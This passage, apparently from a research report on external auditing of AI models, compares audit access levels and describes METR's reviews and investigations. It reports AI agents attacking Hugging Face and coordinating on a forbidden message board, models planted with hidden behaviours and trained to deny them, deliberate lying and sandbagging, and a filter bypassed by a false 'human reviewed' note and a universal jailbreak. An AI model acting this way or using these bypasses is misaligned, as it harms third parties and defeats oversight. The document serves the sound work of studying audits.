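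*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it measures something different. Its method changes a language model's activations to see how far a concept influences the model's predictions, whereas Goyal and colleagues measure a difference in average outputs. The method often found substantial bias where a black-box test showed little. A second black-box test, which altered the inputs in another way, also found the bias that the first had missed. Access to the internals may therefore have mattered mostly because it showed the auditors where to look.

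### Manipulated answers

To pass an audit, a developer could run a different input through the model and report that answer instead. In the second task, the researchers simulated this by choosing substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but left the model's confidence about the same.

A probe given only the reported prediction did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone does not indicate which input produced it. Averaged over the other settings, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had something to compare with the input.

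These gains depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching confidence. The model was nearly undecided about those inputs, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. In every version, the developer handed over real activations from the wrong input. A developer who could fabricate convincing activations would be harder to catch.

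### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. Users asked whether statements were true or false, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not those instructions.

On average, giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but about 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this narrow task, a host could therefore provide most of the benefit of white-box access by revealing a single layer.

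The advantage of fuller access shrinks when the auditor doesn't know what kind of lie to expect. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the new settings, where a model under pressure from a user with harmful aims gave a different answer from its usual one, Llama's probe scored 0.570 with word probabilities and 0.492, about chance, with every layer. Extra access may have led the probe to learn features of the training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, instead of features of lying in general. An external team looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception faces conditions closer to the tests on other kinds of lie.

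### What access can be exchanged for

The results for Mistral include a clear example of a level curve. With the largest probe, three quite different sets of resources give a mean AUROC of about 0.88:

| What the auditor sees | Transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities | 3,000 | 0.883 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 180 | 0.884 |
| The same, plus four hidden layers | 100 | 0.885 |

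A host that won't share any of Mistral's activations could instead give the auditor about 17 times as many transcripts. Once the auditor has activations from one layer, access to three more reduces the number of transcripts needed by only another 80.

The amount of data needed to make up for not having a hidden layer varies a great deal between models. The next table compares the most data without hidden layers to the least data with one hidden layer, again using the largest probe.

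| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Goyal and colleagues report that extra data can make up for missing layers only on Mistral, but with 30 times as many transcripts, it almost does so on Gemma too. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts were not enough. More varied data might narrow the gap, because the 3,000 transcripts came from only about 300 statements per model, each repeated several times. A contract that set the same exchange rate between transcripts and layers for every model would still be a mistake.

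Auditors can also use more computing power to make up for less access, but the gain is small. Averaged over the four models with 3,000 transcripts, a 2,000-parameter probe scored 0.976 with access to one hidden layer and 0.981 with access to two. A 30,000-parameter probe with access to one layer also scored 0.981.

If a host manipulates its model's answers and the auditor sees only predictions, more queries or a larger probe don't make up for the lack of deeper access. Even with 1,400 queries per model and a 100,000-parameter probe, the score stays near 0.50. In negotiations, a host that offers more queries instead of deeper access is offering more of the evidence that it could falsify.

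All these rates depend on the probes. The paper describes its scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. The probes read a compressed version of each hidden layer, with 256 numbers in place of Mistral's 5,120. In an appendix experiment, logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.994 on Mistral with 3,000 transcripts when given the full version of one layer, compared with 0.964 for the best probe. Adding all the other layers raised the regression's score only to 0.997. Much of Mistral's apparent need for deeper access was therefore a result of the compression.

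### White-box and black-box tools compared

The advantage of white-box access is uneven in other comparisons too. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

The largest comparison is AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and the models were trained not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

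The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One made the model continue raw text, another made it write the user's next message, and the third forced it to begin its answer with chosen words. For each tool, a second AI model generated a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with chat.

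White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the hardest models they did slightly worse than chat, and no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent often had useful evidence from a model's activations but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

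AuditBench provides little evidence that every audit needs access to activations. But the three successful black-box tools need control over the raw text that reaches the model, so auditors couldn't use them if a host's "black-box access" were only an ordinary chat window.

Queries alone can also reveal faults in other kinds of model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test on 32 models trained on data from real patients. The AI auditor saw only predictions and found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a later check. A host given such a list would need staff to check which problems were real.

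### Differences from a real audit

The first two tasks in the study by Goyal and colleagues use classifiers with only 865 parameters each. The largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. No external team could approach that ratio with a commercial language model. The lie-detection task uses much larger models, but every transcript is already labelled for whether the reply is a lie. In a real audit, someone would first have to produce those labels, and 3,000 reliable ones might be harder to get than access to a hidden layer.

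Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours may not succeed on natural ones. Natural sandbagging could be easier or harder to find than the planted kind. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about its strategy might give itself away, or might adapt to resist the auditors.

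These experiments largely leave out internal documents and files. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested one use for them in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases so that its tests would look more like ordinary use. A measure of how realistic the tests looked rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the audited models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly.

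None of these experiments measures what a host's staff contribute or what a team loses while it negotiates for access. Timing in the sandbagging experiment began only when the auditors received the models, and they could prepare and check their methods beforehand. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their grid to internal documents, logs and the length of an audit. Adding staff time would be harder, because researchers would have to vary how quickly and how well people answer an auditor's questions.

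## Tools, staff time and money in surveys and participants' accounts

Evidence on staff time, which those experiments leave out, comes mostly from interviews with auditors and from accounts by hosts and external teams of their work together. These sources describe many demands on time and money but quantify few of them. For example, Anthropic has twice described what its staff contributed to outside testing without saying how many hours they spent.

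### Audit tools

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, from early 2024. They counted any resource that auditors use, including software, services and written frameworks. They found most of the tools in 2022 and added more until September 2023. They also held 27 interviews with 35 auditors and tool builders from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. The table groups the tools by audit stage.

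| Stage of the audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 45 |
| Identifying and managing standards | 195 |
| Transparency infrastructure | 13 |
| Collecting data | 43 |
| Analysing performance | 126 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
| Advocating for changes | 14 |

The figures add up to more than 390, so some tools must count towards several stages. Auditors could choose from many standards and performance tests, but had almost no tools for communicating results. Interviewees struggled to find tools, get good, uncompromised data and apply consistent methods, and often adapted existing tools or built their own. Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

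The catalogue is now mainly of historical interest. It covers AI of every kind, including recommendation systems and automated decision systems. The external audits it describes were mostly voluntary studies of products already in use, and a team working inside an AI developer has different problems. The researchers also recruited interviewees through professional contacts and referrals and searched for tools in English, so the sample leans towards their own circles.

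Running even a good test can take a lot of work, as Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) illustrates. Anthropic's engineers put considerable effort into just installing BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors. Running all of them took too long and some contained bugs, so Anthropic dropped the collection. Another set of tests, HELM, required little engineering from Anthropic because researchers at Stanford University run it themselves and only needed access to the models. But they prompted every developer's model in the same way, without the conversation format that Anthropic had trained Claude to follow. Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers as a result, and Anthropic considered the scores misleading. Any external team that compares several hosts has to choose between a uniform test and one that suits each model.

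Installation has since become easier, at least for standard tests. With Inspect Evals, an open library of tests from the UK government, a user can put a model's name and access key in a settings file and start a set of school science questions with one command, according to the library's *ARC* documentation page. METR has released Hawk, its platform for large-scale evaluations, as open-source software. Its intended users include at least one government unit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). These tools save engineering time, but they don't give an auditor trustworthy data from a host, which Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees also found hard to get.

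### What each side has to supply

External teams bring a good deal of their own material. For its report on the risks of AI agents inside four companies, METR used four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR brought a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them at the start.

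Some things, however, only the host can supply. The table combines what hosts and teams have described with the needs in the written proposals.

| Need | What the team brings | What only the host can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tasks, scoring rules, harness and often a sandbox | The prompt format and settings that suit the model |
| Model | A list of the versions it needs | Those versions, and keys that open them |
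| Capacity | An estimate of how many runs it will make | Sufficient query limits, and warning of interruptions |
| Safeguards | Methods of attack | The design, known weaknesses and scores of the filters |
| Documents | A checklist and specific questions | Internal reports, unredacted data and answers |
| People | Specialists in the risk under study | A liaison, and engineers who are free to talk |
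| Security | Trained staff and secure devices | Limits on each account, and the power to shut it off |

A team can prepare nearly everything in the middle column before it has a contract. Most items in the right-hand column require time from people who know the model well, and those people are usually busy preparing its release.

### The host's staff time

Anthropic's 2023 post, by Deep Ganguli and three colleagues, includes an early public account of what hosting external evaluators requires. Anthropic had expected its collaboration with METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, to be straightforward, but it needed "significant science and engineering support". Some Anthropic staff helped full-time, which took resources away from the company's own evaluations.

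Someone who took part in the work later gave a more practical explanation in an online comment. Anthropic was overhauling the systems that ran its models, while the evaluators needed a model that stayed available and could handle a large volume of requests. Keeping the model running during the overhaul, with proper access control, was a nuisance. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their contacts. The participant admitted that this account was oversimplified, and thought that giving an evaluator access takes very little effort once the set-up exists.

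Beyond the engineering, Anthropic says that getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities is a research problem in itself, and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies. The Alignment Research Center had not told Anthropic everything about its methods, since auditors often hold back details to protect the integrity of a test. When Anthropic's staff saw the final report, they realised they could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods.

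Secrecy can keep a host's engineers from correcting mistakes in a test, such as a bad prompt format, but without it the host could prepare its model for the test. To let the engineers correct such mistakes, an external team might explain its general method and share a few practice tasks with them while keeping the scored tasks secret.

The post reports that one of Anthropic's best engineers spent an uninterrupted week on a much smaller job, implementing and testing BBQ, a public test of social bias. Some models then scored 0, which means no bias, but only because they weren't answering the questions. The staff were pleased with the scores until a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether this was happening. An external team can make the same mistake with an unfamiliar model, and a ten-minute conversation with the right engineer may prevent it from publishing a meaningless result.

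By 2025, Anthropic was describing outside testing more favourably. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company reports on about a year of work with the two government institutes. The institutes tested its classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get harmful material out of a model. Anthropic gave them:

- prototypes of the filters before release;
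- versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected;
- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content rules;
- the filters' scores while the testers worked, so that they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding.

During critical phases, Anthropic's staff were in contact with the testers every day and held frequent technical discussions with them.

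The testers got past an early filter by adding a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the text. They also developed a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works for many different harmful requests, which disguised the exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one attack would have left similar ones open. The company would have had to fix the weakness even if a criminal had found it first, but this kind of repair can take far longer than answering the testers' questions. An organisation that budgets only for the testing period will have nobody available to do it.

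Anthropic concludes that deeper access helps red teams find more sophisticated weaknesses and that long collaborations uncover problems that single evaluations miss. It also recommends combining expert teams with public bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This is a host's account of a successful partnership, and it doesn't compare the results with those of a team that had less access or time. Anthropic also doesn't say whether hosting had become cheaper since 2023. Testers who return to the same host probably need less help because they already know its systems, but someone would have to record the hours to confirm it.

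In document reviews, staff spend time answering the reviewers' questions. Anthropic gave METR (2026) more than two dozen answers for its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Some may have taken a few minutes and others days of searching through records. METR has published its checklist of questions, though not Anthropic's answers. This could reduce the work for other hosts, who could start gathering evidence before a review begins.

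The host's employees also have to feel free to talk. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with external evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside teams. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that fear is widespread, giving engineers time to meet an external team will achieve little unless the host also tells them, preferably in writing, what they may discuss.

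### An invented example of shared set-up

Suppose three external teams want to test the same model. Each needs 80 hours of the host's time for set-up (accounts, connections, model versions and documents) and 40 hours for support during the tests. These numbers are invented. If the host prepares for each team separately, the total is 3 × (80 + 40) = 360 hours. If one set-up serves all three, the total is 80 + (3 × 40) = 200 hours, which is 160 fewer.

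If each of n teams needs s hours of set-up and u hours of support, doing the set-up once for all of them reduces the host's staff time from n(s + u) to s + nu hours. This saves (n − 1)s hours, or s hours for every team after the first.

The result depends on two assumptions that may be wrong:

| Arrangement | Set-up hours | Support hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate set-ups | 240 | 120 | 360 |
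| One set-up that suits everyone | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Half the set-up shared, half specific to each team | 40 + 120 = 160 | 120 | 280 |
| One set-up that suits everyone but takes three times as long to build | 240 | 120 | 360 |

The half-shared arrangement is probably more realistic than full sharing, since red teams and evaluators need different versions of the model. A set-up flexible enough for both may take longer to build than one made for a single team, and if it takes 240 hours, the saving disappears. A fault in a shared system can also hold up all three teams at once.

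To replace the invented numbers, hosts would have to record the hours their staff spend on each engagement, split into negotiation, security checks, set-up, support, review of the draft and repairs. They should also note who did the work, since an hour from the only engineer who understands a filter is harder to spare than an hour from an administrator. Researchers would need to know how much of an earlier set-up the next team reused, and how long each team sat idle because of faults or unanswered questions. Data from one host would be a start, but the figures could be very different for hosts with different systems.

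METR lists eight evaluations, reviews and red-team exercises that it published between March and early November 2026, six of which concerned Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff had logged their time on each of the six, they could make a simple first check of whether the later ones took less.

### The external team's people and money

A host can have everything ready and still find that no suitable team is free. After METR said in 2024 that it had not audited anyone, a member of the group wrote in an online discussion that it could not promise all the leading developers thorough evaluations at short notice, which they understandably found annoying. An Anthropic employee had argued that no outside organisation could yet do the kind of audit critics wanted. The METR member replied that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for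 lighter work such as commenting on a test plan or placing one observer inside a company. Both had an interest in their side of the argument, but both could be right, since a team may be too busy for a full evaluation but have time for a smaller job that the host has not offered.

Money affects capacity mainly through hiring. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the group needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, so it has to compete with those companies' soaring pay. Its recruitment therefore depends on fundraising. METR also said in its 2024 statement on auditing that its future in third-party evaluation depended partly on whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research on how to evaluate models.

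METR's finances have changed since then. In late 2025, it said it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of three areas of work, or $15 million in all (METR 2025). In August 2026, it announced it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The newer figure is about five times as large, but donors may pay commitments over several years, so METR's annual budget may not have grown fivefold.

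METR says its recent hiring has gone well. In its report on March to June 2026, it mentions researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer, and infrastructure contractors who became full-time employees. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff that autumn, according to CNBC. New employees also take time to become useful on confidential work, because they need background checks, training and supervision by experienced staff. A host that wants a particular specialist should therefore book early, even if the team is well funded.

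CNBC reports that METR's policy of taking no money from AI developers also applied to its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on the investigation. Refusing payment does not remove every reason to please a developer, which could withdraw METR's free model access after a critical report. Barnes acknowledges that several developers provide this access for general research as well as for specific evaluations. METR also accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and limits them to less than half of its funding.

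Other testers do take payment. Google paid the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. For-profit testing firms can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC.

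METR's policy is easiest to maintain for a team with large donors and free computing power. Developers usually charge for models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and long tests with AI agents can use enormous numbers of them. If a host charges a small non-profit full price, the team may have to run fewer tests, however many staff it has. Providing free tokens is therefore one of the cheapest ways for a host to help, but free tokens also played a part in a security breach at METR.

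### When a visiting team's security fails

A host that shares an unreleased model or a confidential document has to trust the external team's security as well as its own. METR trains new staff individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. In its policy, METR warns about small slips, such as leaving a revealing event name on a meeting-room display or confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model. It allows only approved applications to run on its computers, and an automated system escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. METR tests its security at least once a year.

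These arrangements were in place in February 2026. The next month, attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server. METR (2026) reports that the researcher was using the server to run AI agents and had put a largely AI-written application on it. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key and, over the next three weeks, used it to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to confidential ones.

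METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, so heavy use did not look strange. Staff were used to error messages about exceeding limits, because unreleased models often produce them for no good reason. METR was not paying for the tokens, so it had no bill to check and no natural ceiling on spending. It also could not set a limit on that kind of key at the time. It has since added spending alerts where possible.

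A host could have limited the damage at little cost. A developer that gives away tokens can agree an expected weekly amount with the team and set up a warning to both sides when use rises well above it. A limit on use should be high enough for legitimate tests and easy to raise, since a low one would stop a large evaluation halfway through. The stolen credits were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, although running the models may cost the developer less than the price of the credits.

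In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and tried to trick staff into revealing theirs. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. Anyone who found a particular bug could have read unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had put confidential model data in it by mistake.

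An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read private data. During the attack, METR turned off almost all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. It put the exposed website back online a few days later, still unaware of the bug. A host with a release date should allow for such an interruption and agree with the team beforehand how quickly it will report a breach.

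These conclusions are METR's own, although its security consultant also checked the findings on the March theft. METR showed the account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. It has hired a head of security, plans to add a full-time security engineer, and now keeps its public websites separate from its internal systems.

A five-person team with a small grant could hardly do the same. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder, and says that independent scrutiny will need better technical infrastructure, audit protocols and access arrangements. A host can spare a small team some of the work by providing secure laptops or letting it run tests on the host's machines. But the host could then watch the tests more easily, so the two sides would have to agree which logs it may keep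 and who may read them.

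## Reviews and visits inside AI companies

Hosts and external teams have already had to settle questions like these. Most of the detailed public accounts come from METR, which usually publishes the terms of an engagement along with its findings. The table compares four METR engagements.

| Engagement | Team and time | Material from the host | Help from staff | Confidential material and publication |
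|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, August–October 2025 | A small METR group; ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data | Written answers, calls, one separate interview | Anthropic reviewed METR's text and changed nothing |
| Review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, February–March 2026 | METR; about four weeks | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review | Answers to more than two dozen questions | METR commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions |
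| Risk assessment of four companies, February–March 2026 | METR; a one-month assessment window | Internal models with raw chains of thought, non-public information | Substantial, but nobody gives hours | Companies approved disclosures about themselves, but not the report |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | Three people; six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

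### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's own argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's first one covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) wrote it as practice for requirements its safety policy might later impose, and published it with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

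On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small group at METR a draft that included its planned redactions, and the two sides used a shared chat channel for questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the rest of METR's staff could not see the material at first. The group also needed Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Two teams that examine the same model may need to discuss their findings, so it makes sense to settle in their contracts whether they can.

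METR had two ways to check Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers so that they could notice mistakes, and it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. METR had completed only one such interview by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can hardly confirm answers on topics ranging from training methods to hidden capabilities.

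A follow-up question about the model's chain of thought was more productive. METR asked whether training had put pressure on it, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave its bad intentions out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff seem to have been mistaken about their own training process, and METR would probably not have discovered this from the draft alone. METR had to take other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

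Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced commercial secrecy and transparency, and whether the missing material mattered to any of its disagreements with Anthropic. METR accepted the redactions but recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about differences between models, because METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

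A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication. METR understood this review as a check for leaks, not for approval of its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. But that understanding was informal, so METR would have had little to rely on if Anthropic had objected to a conclusion.

Anthropic improved the report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. People who read only the final documents would therefore get a better impression of the original report than METR had. In 2026, METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the corrected version. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommends reading the review of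 the original.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also marks where Anthropic's private answers changed the reviewers' minds. They dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic told them that an automated scan had failed on 4% of its training environments, but they still reduced another objection from significant to minor because staff had also looked at those environments themselves. Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, which slightly reduced METR's concern about it, but METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

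METR examined five redactions in that report and thought that publishing any of them would have had significant downsides and little public benefit. However, it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and should have given operational security as a further reason for cutting another. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it gave only in private answers. A review of redactions covers only what a host cuts from a draft, so it would miss an inconvenient fact that the host never included.

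METR's next review, in May, was harsher, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could reuse some confidential material from an earlier review, so Anthropic did not have to supply everything again.

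Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of these reviews. In May it did so because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The March review also relied partly on people having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A team that reviews a risk report before the model's release has no such evidence, so it will probably need more from the host.

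In all these cases, METR was reviewing an argument made by the company that gave it access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the blogger thezvi wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR later reviewed two sections of the report and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Reviewers commissioned by the Trust would at least answer to someone other than the managers whose argument they were checking.

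### The four-company exercise

METR got more editorial freedom in its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

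The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier contracts, METR had to submit evaluation reports for approval.

However, any company could leave the exercise without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Suppose ten companies join and the two with the most worrying results leave. The report would describe the other eight, and readers would underestimate the risk across the industry without knowing that anyone had left. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. Without this option, some might not have joined.

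Good relations with the companies also influenced METR's smaller decisions. METR challenged only the redactions it considered fairly important. The companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not always tell readers about these removals. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and had little bearing on the overall risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices probably affected them less than they affected what readers could learn about any one company. For example, readers could not learn which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

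METR also wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, both to the assessor and to the public. The pilot had no established template, and staff at each company put substantial effort into working out the process with METR.

Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also hosted the three-week exercises on their monitoring systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), an Anthropic employee initiated the project there, and a METR researcher worked on it inside the company with access to internal systems. At OpenAI, a METR employee worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

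### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood staff also carried out the investigation with the fullest public record of its working conditions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had co-ordinated through a message board that they were not supposed to have. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under, their data and their mistakes as well as their findings.

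On 29 July, the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The two sides agreed to leave out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

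The team's own timeline gives two sets of dates for the first visit, 30–31 July in the heading and 6:30 p.m. on 29 July to 10 p.m. on 31 July in the text. The team had planned only that visit, which it counts as two days. OpenAI invited it back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, which makes six days in all.

The period under investigation is also easy to get wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7–13 July, as does Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a short summary for Redwood with the same title as the full report. The full report's formal period starts on 26 June, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later.

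The team had much better data by the end than at the start:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Limit on the team's use of AI models, in tokens a minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | Better understanding, but most of the relevant activity missing |
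| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | A detailed chronology from nearly complete data |

OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The team could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, so it did not know what the selection had missed. On 3 August, the team proposed a much broader set, but said it could continue without it if the report made the gaps clear. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

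To measure the gap, the team then took 100 random messages from the message board, 15 of which concerned the attack. It searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found the agents behind only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then collected a larger set of transcripts and invited the team back.

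For the final set, the team ran a similar test on 100 messages of all kinds and traced 99 to agents in the transcripts. Because some transcripts had gaps, the team estimated that the set recorded a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The researchers could use the transcripts to see who had written and read particular messages, and they corrected some of their earlier ideas. For example, they learned that a recurring word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

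Any external team that receives records selected by the host could use the same method. The team needs two sets of records that should match, such as messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It draws a random sample from one set and checks how much of it appears in the other. The test takes little work, and the host can repeat it, as OpenAI did.

But the agreed dates excluded some relevant evidence, which sampling could not fix. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team thought this was unlikely to have mattered much, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those last days.

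### The workload and the use of AI analysts

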